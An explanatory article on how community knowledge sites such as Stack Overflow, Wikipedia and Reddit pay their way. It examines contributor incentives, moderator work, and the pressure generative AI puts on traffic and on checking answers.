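# How Community Knowledge Platforms Pay Their Way Under Pressure from AI: Contributors, Moderators and Owners

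## What are community knowledge platforms, and who pays for them?

A community knowledge platform is a website whose main content is knowledge that unpaid members write and anyone can read. Examples include Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Reddit and Quora also carry a good deal of similar material, mixed with conversation and opinion. A company or foundation owns each site but writes almost none of its text.

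The arrangement lasted for about two decades because readers kept arriving, mostly through search engines, and enough of them contributed. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI (software that writes text or code on request) has answered many of the questions that used to bring people to these sites. AI companies trained it partly on what the sites' members had written. Whether the sites can continue depends on what each party puts in and gets back.

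### One question and its readers

In an imaginary but ordinary case, a programmer's Python script stops with an error because it can't decode a character in a data file. She searches the web without finding an answer, so she posts her code and the error message on Stack Overflow. One stranger asks which program produced the file, and another edits the question so that the code displays properly. Within the hour, a third explains that the file uses an older character encoding and gives a one-line fix. It works, so she marks that answer as accepted. Other members vote for it, and the answerer's public score, measured in reputation points, goes up.

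Search engines then list the page, and for years after the conversation ends, people with the same error find it, copy the line and leave, most of them without ever opening an account. Occasionally someone notices that a newer version of Python has made the answer outdated and corrects it. When a newcomer posts the same question, experienced members close the duplicate and link it to the original.

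Contributors are the people who ask, answer, write and edit. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, write that askers get help tailored to their problem, which a manual cannot offer, while answerers sharpen a skill and build a reputation. The archive that benefits everyone else is a by-product of these private gains.

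Volunteer moderators are unpaid members who can close, delete or restrict what others post. On Stack Overflow, the line between them and ordinary contributors is blurry. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) explains that members gain powers as they earn points, first to flag and edit posts and later to close or delete them by agreement with others. Members also elect a few moderators who can act alone on difficult cases. On Reddit, existing moderators or company staff appoint new ones. In return for their work, moderators on both platforms get a better-kept site and some say in how it runs.

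The owner controls the servers, the rules and the income. It pays for hosting, engineers and lawyers. On Stack Exchange, the wider network to which Stack Overflow belongs, it also employs community managers who pass complaints and requests between the company and the members. In exchange, it gets a large body of text that it did not pay anyone to write, and an audience for it. Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow and later left, credits the members with "all the real work" in *Thank You For Being a Friend*, which he wrote to thank them and to warn AI companies against hollowing out such communities. The members do supply the knowledge, but Atwood somewhat understates the owner's contribution. Voting and earned powers are design decisions, and a question-and-answer site without them fills up with duplicates and spam.

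### The main sites

Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow in September 2008 as a more open alternative to Experts Exchange, an older help site for computer professionals. It takes practical programming questions with checkable answers, and members turn away most others. The Stack Exchange network, which grew around it from 2009, applies the same format to other subjects, from the Ubuntu operating system to English usage. Wu and colleagues count 173 sites. Prosus, a Dutch technology group, has owned Stack Overflow since 2021 and paid about 1.8 billion dollars for it, according to Stack Overflow's announcement (2021). New questions on Stack Overflow peaked at 207,169 in March 2014 and were down to 969 in September 2026, according to a count of the site's public data in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

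Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001. It collects encyclopedia articles that many people edit and that should be based on published sources. Unlike question-and-answer sites, it has no askers or accepted answers, and an article's editors are named only in its page history. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit that Wales set up in 2003, runs the servers and owns the trademark.

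Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian founded Reddit in June 2005. It has many thousands of forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators. Much of what people post there is jokes, news and argument, but a large part is knowledge that reference works seldom cover, such as which dishwasher lasts, how a particular surgery feels a month later, or why an old car will not start in the rain. The magazine publisher Condé Nast bought the site in 2006. Reddit has been a listed company since March 2024, so its management answers to stock-market investors.

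Adam D'Angelo and Charlie Cheever, two former Facebook employees, founded Quora in 2009. It takes questions on any subject, and people often answer from professional or personal experience. Quora is still a private company, and it relies less on volunteer moderators than the other sites do. It also runs Poe, an app for talking to AI models from several developers, so the company earns money both from its question-and-answer site and from the kind of AI product that threatens it.

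### Why so many read and so few write

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and people who don't pay can still use it. The page about the decoding error meets both conditions, because reading it doesn't use it up and Stack Overflow doesn't put it behind a paywall. The owner chooses whether to meet the second condition. Experts Exchange, which went live in 1996, went bankrupt in 2001 and came back largely because of unpaid volunteers, still sells memberships alongside free ones. A paywall can support the business that hosts the text, but it also means fewer people read it, which is a drawback for answerers who want their answers to be useful.

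Public goods allow free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to provide it. Suppose an answer takes thirty minutes to write and saves each later reader ten. If 2,000 people read it, it saves them more than 330 hours in total. If an answer takes effort *c* to write and saves each of *n* readers *b*, writing it is worthwhile for the group whenever *n* × *b* is greater than *c*. But the writer receives none of *n* × *b*, so he will write it only if his own return *r* (practice, points, the pleasure of being right) is greater than *c*. Many answers that would be worthwhile for the group are therefore never written, because *r* is too small.

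In effect, the sites have raised *r* and lowered *c* for a small minority and let everyone else read. Kim and colleagues found 926,739 people who posted at least one question or answer on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT appeared. About 95% of them posted fewer than ten times. Only 2.2%, or roughly 20,000 people, posted at least ten times and devoted at least four-fifths of their posts to answering. The nearest figure for readers comes from Wu and colleagues, who put the whole Stack Exchange network at over 100 million visitors a month. Because the first count covers one site over a year and the second covers a network over a month, they don't give an exact ratio, but readers clearly outnumbered writers by something like a hundred to one or more.

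Silent readers supply both the money and the new contributors. They see the advertisements on Reddit or the donation appeal on Wikipedia, and a few in every thousand later start contributing.

They also supply part of the network effect, the gain in a site's value to each user as more people use it. Programmers post their problems where the experts are, and experts go where they find interesting problems. A rival with better software but no members has little to offer either group. Kim and colleagues stress that asking and answering depend on each other, since answerers need questions and a question is of little use without an answer. The effect can also reverse. If askers leave, answerers have less to do and leave too, so the remaining askers wait longer for a reply and have a reason to leave as well.

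An archive loses value more slowly than its community loses contributors. The fix for the decoding error works even if nobody is left to discuss it. But the archive goes out of date as programming languages, laws and appliances change, and only an active community keeps it current.

### Who pays

A site can have many members and still lose money. CodeProject, a site where programmers shared articles and code, had more than 15 million registered users in January 2023. In October 2024 its owner stopped accepting new material, citing heavy financial losses. The sites that have lasted draw on four main kinds of income.

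| Source of income | Who pays, and for what | Which sites rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies, to reach the site's visitors | Reddit and Quora chiefly; Stack Overflow in part |
| Donations | Readers and larger donors, to keep the site free | Wikipedia chiefly |
| Business software | Employers, for a private question-and-answer system | Stack Overflow chiefly |
| Data licensing | AI companies and other large users, for permission or technical access | Reddit and Stack Overflow in part; Wikipedia to a small extent |

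Wikipedia carries no advertising. The Wikimedia Foundation raises much of its money through donation banners on Wikipedia's pages, so it too needs people to visit. It also sells large companies a fast and dependable feed of the articles through Wikimedia Enterprise. Quora sells subscriptions as well as advertising, and Reddit has been selling AI companies access to its posts since 2024.

Stack Overflow has changed its mix of revenue sources the most. In 2021, *Kinda a big announcement*, a post on Joel Spolsky's blog Joel on Software, listed a recruiting service, a way for companies to promote their products to developers, and Stack Overflow for Teams, which lets a firm's staff ask and answer questions about the firm's own code in private. Spolsky called Teams the most important of them. Going by the figures in The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*, Teams was bringing in revenue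 at a rate of $55 million a year by March 2023, against total company revenue of $94 million for the year. The company's blog now lists three products at the top: Stack Internal, the successor to Teams; data licensing; and advertising.

That mix makes the company less dependent on the public site than an outsider might guess. Prosus reports Stack Overflow's revenue together with that of GoodHabitz, which sells online training, and the joint figure rose by 11% to 189 million dollars in the year to March 2026. Prosus' *Summary from the annual report* (2026) attributes most of the growth to Stack Overflow, but it also attributes a large write-down in the value of the two businesses to generative AI. The number of new questions on the public site collapsed over the same months. An owner's income can evidently grow while the community's activity falls, at least for a time, and such an owner has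 less reason to worry about the volunteers than one that relies on income from page views.

### Who may reuse the text

The owner's control over the archive depends on the licence under which members publish. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both use a Creative Commons share-alike licence, a standard text that any author can attach to a work. It lets anyone copy, change and even sell the material. The two main conditions are that they credit the author and publish any altered version under the same licence. A magazine could print the answer about the decoding error and charge for the issue, as long as it named the answerer, pointed to the licence and noted any changes.

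Contributors keep their copyright, but neither they nor the owner can withdraw the permission to copy their posts. Anyone who already has a data dump, a downloadable copy of the public content, may keep sharing it and may use it to start a rival site. This protects members if an owner tries to make the archive private property, but it also limits what the owner can sell. Stack Overflow cannot offer an AI company exclusive rights to text that anyone may copy, though it can offer fast access, up-to-date content, convenient formats and a contract. Its terms of service also give it a separate, permanent right to use members' posts commercially. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI company that trains a model on share-alike text must credit the authors or share anything in return.

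Reddit's members keep ownership of what they write and may publish it elsewhere, but they give the company a free, worldwide and permanent licence to use it, alter it and pass it on to business partners. The terms expressly mention training AI models. They give the public no general permission to copy posts, so nobody can rely on them to copy a whole subreddit as they could copy Wikipedia. Reddit can therefore bargain over its archive as a whole. Quora's terms resemble Reddit's.

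### Where an AI answer breaks in

Suppose someone who would once have been the 2,001st reader of that page gets the decoding error today. A search engine shows him an AI summary with the one-line fix above the links, and he never clicks. The site loses his visit, any money it might have made by showing him an advertisement or a donation appeal, and the small chance that he would have spotted a mistake and corrected it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more to check the source of an AI answer. The company ran the survey itself, and people who had stopped visiting were probably less likely to fill it in, so the true loss may be larger.

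The question can also be missing from the platform. If the programmer with the original problem had asked a chatbot, she might have had her fix in seconds, and no stranger would have needed to ask about the file. But Kim and colleagues point out that the community doesn't check such private exchanges or keep them in a searchable archive. This hardly matters for an error that someone explained on Stack Overflow in 2012, but an error in software released last month has no public answer yet, and now perhaps nobody will write one.

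Contributors can lose their reward even when people keep using their answers. A reader who gets the fix through an AI model casts no vote, leaves no thanks and may never learn who worked it out. Stack Overflow complains that AI tools use its members' answers without always giving them credit. Yet in a company post of October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, its head of community presents much the same development as a sign of health, because developers still benefit from the site's knowledge through other tools. That may be true for the company, which can charge the makers of those tools, but the person who wrote the answer gets nothing from the sale.

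## Why do people contribute without pay?

Stack Overflow does not pay people for answers, so they contribute only if their own return, *r*, outweighs the effort, *c*. But *r* combines several largely unrelated rewards. People who answer because they like hard puzzles may not notice if half the readers leave, and those trying to impress employers may stop as soon as they find a job.

### What contributors get out of it

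The sites make reputation among peers the most visible reward. The stranger who fixed the decoding error earned points in front of people who could judge the quality of his fix. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes contributing as a trade in which people share what they know when reputation, reciprocity or belonging outweighs the time and effort.

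Reciprocity can be direct or generalised. In direct reciprocity, each person gives because they expect something back from the other. This works in a small subreddit where the same thirty people meet every week, but two members of Stack Overflow may never meet again. Generalised reciprocity, in which a member helps one person and expects help from someone else in turn, suits a large site better.

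It is less certain that people contribute because they expect help in return. Wasko and Faraj (2005), in *Why Should I Share?*, studied an online network that supported a professional legal association, using a survey and records of what members had posted. Members contributed when they thought it would improve their professional reputation, when they had experience to share and when they already had ties to others in the network. To the researchers' surprise, expecting help in return made no difference. Pang and colleagues, reviewing later work, conclude that expectations of reciprocity do help to sustain participation. The setting may explain part of the disagreement, since lawyers can gain clients through a good reputation among their peers, unlike pseudonymous Wikipedia editors.

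Contributors also learn. Explaining a fix to a stranger exposes gaps in their own understanding, and other members quickly point out any they miss.

Career signalling means showing employers a skill that they cannot easily observe. It works only if the display is easier for a skilled person than for an unskilled one, as answering a hard question correctly used to be. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (Xu, Nian and Cabral, 2020) compared what Stack Overflow members did before and after finding a new job. Activity that earned points fell by about a quarter, while activity that earned none fell by less than a tenth. A new job leaves less time for both, but the larger fall in activity that earned points suggests that some of it was meant to impress employers. Stack Overflow closed its own recruiting service in 2022, which removed one direct route from a good answer to a job offer.

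Some people enjoy the work. Others believe that knowledge should be free, a motive that probably matters more on Wikipedia, where writers get little public credit.

Audience size affects several of these motives. People gain status only when others see their work, and someone who wants to be useful would rather help 2,000 people than two, because she counts a little of the readers' benefit as her own. In the earlier example, a 30-minute answer saves its 2,000 readers 20,000 minutes in all. If she values a minute of a stranger's time at one four-hundredth of a minute of her own, those savings are worth 50 minutes to her, more than the 30 she spends, so she writes the answer even without points or practice.

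### How Stack Overflow keeps score

The writer of an answer to the decoding question gains 10 reputation points for each vote in its favor and loses 2 for each vote against it. If the asker accepts the answer, the writer gains another 15, so twenty favorable votes and an acceptance earn 215 points. According to a passage quoted in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019), acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, who may never come back to mark a better one.

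Questions earn points too, though the company has changed how many. According to *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018), a vote for a question was worth 10 points at the launch in 2008, the same as a vote for an answer. The company later cut it to 5, partly because it reasoned that askers were already rewarded with answers. *Gender Differences* examined a return to 10 as one way to narrow the gap between men's and women's scores, but warned that members might behave differently once the rules stopped favouring answers. Stack Overflow returned to 10 in 2019.

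A single vote means far more to a newcomer than to a veteran. *Good Question!* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which researchers gave votes to questions at random, reports that the median participant began with 15 points, so one vote raised that score by two-thirds. The highest score recorded in *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018) was 963,731, the equivalent of more than 96,000 votes for answers. *Good Question!* also points out that a vote both encourages the writer and moves the post up in the site's search results and listings. If someone posts more after receiving votes, the cause may be the praise or the extra attention.

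Points also unlock privileges. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) quotes the company's description of reputation as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". For most of the site's history, a member needed 15 points to upvote a post, 50 to comment on other people's posts, 125 to downvote, 2,000 to edit any post without review and 3,000 to vote to close questions. The score therefore both rewards members and selects people for unpaid maintenance work, although skill at answering is only loosely related to skill at judging other people's questions. It also gives members a reason to cheat, for instance by trading votes between accounts. *Reputation Gaming* examines such fraud.

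Unlike wages, points keep accumulating after the work is done. A good answer from 2012 can receive votes for a decade, as long as people visit the page and vote.

Badges are named awards shown on a member's profile. The Editor badge rewards a first edit and takes a minute to earn. Great Answer requires a score of 100 on a single answer, and Famous Question requires 10,000 views on a question. Other badges require repeating an action a set number of times, so researchers can observe how members behave as they approach that number.

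### What happens as a badge comes near

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, began with a model of one user choosing what to do next. He can ask, answer, vote or do something away from the site, and he has a preferred mix of these activities, *p*. He may choose a different mix, *x*, but departing from his preferences has a cost, *g*. After each action he carries on with probability *θ* and otherwise leaves for good. In a slightly simplified notation, his utility when he has taken the set of actions *a* is

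*U*(*a*) = *B*(*a*) + *θ* × *E*[*U*(next)] − *g*(*x*, *p*)

Here *B*(*a*) is the value of the badges he already holds, and *E*[*U*(next)] is his expected utility after his next action. Anderson and colleagues set the penalty *g* to the squared distance between the two mixes, so it is small for slight departures and grows steeply for larger ones.

They solved the problem by working backwards from the last badge. Once the user has earned it, he has no reason to depart from his preferred mix, so *x* equals *p*. One action earlier, a small change in behaviour brings the badge noticeably closer, so he shifts his mix towards the required activity. Further back, the badge influences him less because he may leave before earning it. If *θ* is 0.99 and every action counts towards the badge, someone ten actions away has a 90% chance of lasting long enough, while someone 300 actions away has a 5% chance.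 The model therefore predicts that the rewarded activity will increase as the user approaches the badge and drop back immediately after he earns it. Part of the increase replaces other tasks on the site, and part replaces things the user would have done elsewhere.

To test this, Anderson and colleagues used a complete log of actions on Stack Overflow from July 2008 to the end of 2010. They studied two badges whose progress members could follow, Civic Duty, for 300 votes of any kind, and Electorate, for 600 votes on questions. Electorate also requires a minimum share of question votes, but nearly everyone who reached 600 had met it. They aligned members by the day they earned the badge, keeping only those who were active at least 60 days before and 60 days after. Voting rose substantially as members approached the badge, then fell almost at once to near its earlier level. Asking and answering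 hardly changed. Before earning Electorate, members also voted less on answers, which did not count towards the 600.

A peak of this kind can partly be an illusion. People who vote in bursts will usually cast their 300th vote during a burst, so average voting will peak around that day even if nobody cares about the badge. A second test in the same paper is less exposed to this problem. It measured what members with the same numbers of past question and answer votes did next, regardless of the date. Their choices shifted towards voting on questions just before the 600th question vote and away from it just after.

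Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) later fitted a different model to thousands of Stack Overflow users in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* and concluded that steering by badges is less widespread than researchers had believed. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) likewise found that the effect depends on the type of user. Some members do seem to work towards badges, but fewer than the average curve suggests.

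Both badges in the 2013 paper reward voting, which takes a second, so they do little to explain why anyone spends half an hour on an answer. Anderson and colleagues also noticed that members voted more favourably on questions before getting the Electorate badge than afterwards, so some of the additional votes may have been careless. In their simulations, badges had the largest effect on activities that people would otherwise avoid, and the best threshold was surprisingly high. A user who would normally perform the rewarded action about five times before leaving responded most to a badge that required 75 actions. Badges are therefore a sensible way to get chores done, but those chores depend on people already writing answers.

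### Awards handed out at random

People who receive awards usually contribute more than people who don't, but they may have received the awards because they were already contributing more. Two experiments on Wikipedia avoided this problem by giving awards at random, one among its busiest editors and one among newcomers.

In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) started with the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous 30 days and kept the most active 1%. They excluded administrators and anyone who had already received a barnstar, an informal award that one editor posts on another's page. They randomly selected 200 of the remaining editors, gave barnstars to half and followed all 200 for 90 days.

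The study reports that a barnstar raised median productivity by 60%, but its published medians suggest a smaller effect. The typical recipient made 2.94 times as many article edits in the 90 days after the award as in the 30 days before it. The figure for the control group was 2.21, so the recipients' ratio was one-third higher. Because the second period was three times as long, a ratio of 3 would mean an unchanged pace. Recipients almost kept their earlier pace, while the control group slowed by about a quarter. The barnstar seems to have prevented a decline more than it inspired extra work. Fourteen editors in the control group stopped editing altogether, compared with five recipients.

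Twelve recipients later got more barnstars from other editors, compared with two people in the control group. Before the first of these new awards, the twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients, so the standing they gained from the original barnstar appears to have attracted the later ones.

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports a much larger experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, where keeping newcomers was a problem. New editors were more likely to be warned than welcomed, and experienced editors had to approve their changes before readers could see them. With a group of respected Wikipedians, Gallus created an award called Edelweiss with Star. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she screened about 3,000 new editors and removed vandals, advertisers and people who had barely edited. From the remaining 370 or so,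 she chose 150 at random to receive the award. It came with no money, and because most editors use pseudonyms, it was of no use on a CV.

The final comparison covered 4,007 newcomers. Among those who received an award, 42% edited again in the following month, compared with 35% of those who did not. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. Recipients remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. They were also more willing to work behind the scenes, such as by discussing policy, which suggests that the award made some of them feel like members of the community.

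Gallus's result is the more reliable of the two because of its size, though it covers only the roughly one in eight newcomers who passed the screening. The award may also have worked partly because it seemed scarce. Recipients read that there had been over 4,000 newcomers that month, but not that the winners had been picked at random from the finalists. The award would presumably mean less to recipients if Wikipedia gave it to everybody.

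### When the audience shrinks

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia on the mainland. Editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still contribute, but they had lost a large part of their audience. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Standard theory about public goods suggests that they should have contributed more, since people in a smaller group can rely less on others to do the work.

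Zhang and Zhu explain this by social benefits, which grow with both the amount a person contributes and the number of people around to appreciate it. Editors who put more value on these benefits cut back more, which supports the explanation. The block offers unusually good evidence because the editors they studied had no part in causing it. However, it does not isolate the effect of losing readers. Many of the missing mainlanders had also been editors, so those who remained lost collaborators, opponents in arguments and new articles to correct. Some of the 42.8% drop probably occurred because they had less to do.

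### Would money work better?

Economists have a reason to doubt that paying volunteers makes them contribute more. Money or another outside reward can reduce unpaid motivation, an effect called crowding out. A volunteer who takes 50 cents for an answer may start to think of it as badly paid work, and other people can no longer tell whether she is generous or wants the money. Suppose her unpaid motivation is *r*, the effort of writing is *c*, the payment is *m*, and the payment reduces her unpaid motivation by *k*. She writes only if *r* − *k* + *m* is greater than *c*, so any payment smaller than *k* makes her less likely to write.

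Gallus cites research from 2000 by Gneezy and Rustichini, which found that small payments can be less effective than no payment. In one experiment, students collected for charity door to door. Those promised an amount equal to 1% of what they raised collected less than unpaid students. Those promised 10% collected more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid students. Gallus argues that awards are less likely to reduce effort because they don't put a price on the work, although people who find them controlling may also lose motivation.

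Google opened a paid question-and-answer service, Google Answers, in 2002, before Stack Overflow existed. Askers offered between 2 and 200 dollars, and Google-approved researchers kept three-quarters of the fee. Anyone else could comment without pay. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2010) found that higher fees brought longer answers but not better ones. *Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites* (Harper and colleagues, 2008) rated the service's answers above those on free sites and found that paying more did improve them. Google Answers stopped taking new questions at the end of 2006, while Yahoo Answers, where anybody could ask and answer for free, lasted until 2021. Google Answers seems to have produced decent work, but few people would pay for an answer when they could get one free elsewhere.

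Quora made the mistake of paying for questions rather than answers. Its Partner Program, which began in 2018, paid selected members according to the traffic and advertising their questions attracted. Questions can take much less time and knowledge to write than answers, so participants had a strong incentive to post them in bulk. Other members complained about the many trivial and near-identical questions. In 2021 Quora shifted towards paying for answers, giving writers a share of the income from its Quora+ subscription and letting them charge for access to their own Spaces, the site's topic pages.

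Reddit's Contributor Program started in the United States in September 2023 and later spread to other countries. Readers buy an award called gold and give it to posts they like, and members with enough karma, Reddit's reputation points, can exchange the gold they receive for cash. At launch the rate was 90 cents or a dollar for each gold, depending on karma. Like a tip, the payment isn't promised in advance, so it may weaken people's other motives for contributing less than a fixed fee would. But readers tip posts that amuse or move them, so careful practical instructions, such as how to bleed a radiator, are unlikely to earn much.

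None of these schemes tested crowding out, because the companies did not assign payment at random and compare the results. Google Answers failed against a free competitor, and Quora had trouble because people responded too readily to the money.

Cost is another obstacle to paying contributors. Kim and colleagues counted about 2.48 million answers on Stack Overflow in the two years to November 2023. If each took half an hour and the company paid $60 an hour, the answers would have cost about $37 million a year, or about two-fifths of its revenue at the time. A payment the company could easily afford would be closer to the token sums that, according to the theory, can be counterproductive.

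### How AI could weaken each motive

The claims below are predictions, because the experiments on awards and audiences all took place before ChatGPT. Measuring who has left since 2022 is a separate task.

Chatbots threaten the reputation that contributors earn, because points depend on visitors' votes and people who get a fix from a chatbot don't vote. Newcomers would suffer most. A member who once needed two years to collect 2,000 points might need four, and fewer people would gain the power to edit and tidy the archive.

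A smaller audience also matters to people who write to be useful. In the example of the 30-minute answer, the writer valued helping 2,000 readers at 50 minutes of her own time. She would value helping 1,000 at 25 minutes, so she would no longer write the answer. The Chinese block suggests that such losses can be large, but it happened overnight and every editor knew about it, whereas readers drift away to AI gradually. Some contributors may also count people who get their knowledge through a model as part of their audience, although those people never thank them.

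Reciprocity could also weaken because a programmer who can solve her problems with a chatbot needs other people's goodwill less, and so has less reason to build it up. Kim and colleagues note that when contributors leave, those who remain lose company as well as help. If Wasko and Faraj are right about reciprocity, losing company would do more harm than losing the help they expected.

AI tools could make contributions less useful as a signal to employers. Kim and colleagues point out that these tools reduce the expertise, confidence and time needed to write an answer. That could bring in people who previously had nothing to offer, which would benefit the site. But once a beginner can paste in a fluent answer within a minute, an employer can infer little from it. Points earned before November 2022 should remain better evidence of skill than points earned since, which is discouraging for people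 just starting out.

Learning and enjoyment may weaken less than other motives, at least for experts. If AI takes over routine questions first, a larger share of those left will be difficult, and people who like puzzles will have fewer dull ones to sort through. But inexperienced answerers practised on the routine questions, and a site that offers only hard problems gives them nowhere to begin.

People who contribute because they believe in free knowledge may react to AI in different ways. Those who mainly want information to spread may be pleased that it reaches people through a model who would never have found the page, while others may feel that they gave their work to the public and a company is now selling it. Pang and colleagues warn that the platforms' own attempts to adapt to AI could hasten the decline if they violate the community's sense of reciprocity.

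## What do volunteer moderators do, and what does AI-written text add to their work?

Volunteer moderators close duplicate questions, remove spam, settle disputes, suspend users who cheat and write local rules. This work brings few votes and little thanks, so moderators mostly miss the rewards that keep people answering questions. Since late 2022, they have also had to decide whether a person wrote a given text and whether that matters.

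### How moderators get their powers

Stack Overflow's members elect their most powerful moderators, but ordinary members of a subreddit have no formal vote on theirs. Whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator and decides whom else to invite. Wu and colleagues borrow the term "implicit feudalism" for communities in which one person or a small group keeps control indefinitely.

Wikipedia's administrators can delete pages, block accounts and lock articles, but they have no special authority over article content. On the English edition, a candidate for administrator traditionally answers public questions for a week while other editors declare support or opposition. Candidates normally succeed with more than about 75% support and fail with less than about 65%, and senior volunteers called bureaucrats decide the cases in between. Since 2024, editors have also held elections by secret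 ballot, partly because the public questioning discouraged good candidates.

| Site | Who grants the powers | Who can take them away |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | The points system for limited powers; voters for full ones | Chiefly the company |
| Reddit | The subreddit's existing moderators, occasionally company staff | More senior moderators; company staff |
| English Wikipedia | Other editors, by discussion or ballot | Other editors, by petition and a new vote; an elected committee |

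Elected moderators can cite their election when a decision is unpopular. Reddit moderators are appointed, so they can only tell unhappy members to start their own subreddit, which is little help when all the readers are in the old one. But appointment is quicker than election, so a Reddit team facing a wave of spam can add three people the same evening.

### What the work is worth

According to earlier research, Reddit moderators value their independence and the chance to fit the rules to their own community. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) summarises this research and estimates what the moderators' work would cost at market rates.

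Normally, only a subreddit's moderators can see the log of who removed, approved or banned what, so the researchers needed communities willing to share. They got 84 logs through a bot that some subreddits use to publish theirs, and persuaded the moderators of another 42 to give them access. Without automated accounts, the logs contained more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people.

A log records when an action ended but not when it began. If a moderator's previous action came no more than 60 seconds earlier, Li and colleagues counted the gap as working time. After a longer gap they could not tell work from absence, so they assigned the moderator's own median time for that type of action. They then used a regression to relate each person's daily working time to things anyone can see, such as how many comments the person posted in an official capacity. Applied to the 21,522 active moderators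 they identified across Reddit, the regression gave 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate of American content moderators on the freelance marketplace Upwork, the sum is

466 × 365 × $20 ≈ $3.4 million a year,

or 2.8% of Reddit's revenue in 2019.

The hours are a lower bound because the logs omit much of the work, such as answering private messages from members, arguing about hard cases on Discord and programming bots. The researchers also could not include private subreddits. But the dollar figure is a minimum only if $20 is the right wage. At the median rate for moderators in the Philippines, where large platforms employ many of them, the same hours would cost $1 million.

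The 60-second rule also matters when applying the estimate to AI-written text, because the method undercounts the time spent on careful decisions, although it handles quick ones well. If a moderator spends ten minutes investigating a suspicious post before removing it, the method counts only the time of a typical removal, perhaps a few seconds.

Spread evenly, 466 hours comes to 78 seconds per moderator per day. But in the researchers' sample, the busiest tenth of moderators did 68% of the logged work, each spending between 3 and 40 minutes a day. If a few of them quit, the site loses a disproportionate share of its moderation work.

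Volunteer moderators have reasons to quit. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, describes contested decisions, high expectations and little support from the platform, and notes that many moderators burn out. A former Stack Exchange community manager told Wu and colleagues that the moderation system had suited a much smaller network and that the company had not fixed it. Other interviewees felt that the company did not notice their work at all.

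### Strict rules and newcomers

When moderators close a newcomer's duplicate question, they leave readers with one good page instead of many thin ones, but they also tell the newcomer publicly that she should not have asked.

If members close 100 duplicate questions that would each have taken an expert 15 minutes to answer again, they save 25 hours of expert work. But suppose two of the 100 askers would have become regular answerers, and the closure puts one of them off. If she would have written 60 answers at half an hour each, the site loses 30 hours of expert work, more than it saved. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if newcomers were slightly harder to discourage. But moderators see the saving the same day, while nobody sees the loss of a future answerer, so moderators will probably close too many questions rather than too few.

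The evidence that strictness helps comes largely from loyal members who stayed. Stack Exchange members told Wu and colleagues that a well-kept archive made contributing worthwhile, and one praised a system in which the top one or two answers settle the matter, so that nobody has to read a hundred posts. When the company proposed letting people vote without first earning points, members objected that inexperienced voters would push bad answers up the page. Quora had trouble with near-identical questions after it started paying people to ask questions, which gives the members' view some independent support.

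*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) linked the fall in Wikipedia's active editors after 2007 to tighter quality control. Well-meaning newcomers became more likely to have their edits reversed, and those whose edits were reversed were less likely to stay. The researchers read newcomers' edits to judge their good faith, so vandals do not explain the pattern, although people whose first edits are clumsy may also be less committed to begin with. On Stack Overflow, the number of questions was falling long before ChatGPT, and many former members blame an unfriendly reception.

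Two experiments suggest that when newcomers get guidance matters as much as how strict the rules are. In *We Don't Do That Here*, Ford, Lustig and colleagues (2018) sent Stack Overflow newcomers to a chat room where experienced members commented on their draft questions before anyone else saw them. The mentored questions scored about 50% higher on average than unmentored ones, though people who accept help may be more careful anyway. Matias (2019) used random assignment on r/science, a strictly moderated subreddit, and found that posting the rules at the top of a discussion made newcomers more likely to obey them and considerably more likely to join in. A rule puts off fewer people if they see it before posting than if moderators enforce it afterwards. Mentoring takes a lot of volunteers' time, however, while posting a notice takes almost none.

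### Seconds to write, minutes to check

An answer used to take half an hour to write, which limited how much any one person could post. If 20 members each paste five AI-written answers into a site in a day, at 30 seconds an answer, they spend 50 minutes in total. A moderator who needs ten minutes to check each answer by running the code, opening the links and looking at the member's other posts would need nearly 17 hours to check all 100. In the same 50 minutes, the members could have written only one or two answers by hand, which would have taken about a quarter of an hour to check.

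Checking the 100 answers would take seventeen hours, about as much time as 770 average Reddit moderators together logged in a day in 2020. The logs miss slow work, so they somewhat understate the time moderators spend. Still, no volunteer team has seventeen hours to spare, so most of the answers would stay up unchecked.

As AI models improve, moderators have to check more answers to find each error. If each answer takes 10 minutes to check and half of the AI-written answers are wrong, a moderator finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If one in twenty is wrong, it takes 200 minutes. Unchecked answers then do less harm, but checking them is more discouraging, and the remaining errors are scattered among many correct answers. There is an argument at that point for leaving the answers alone, but also one for not wanting them on the platform, because anyone who would like a chatbot's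 answer can ask the chatbot.

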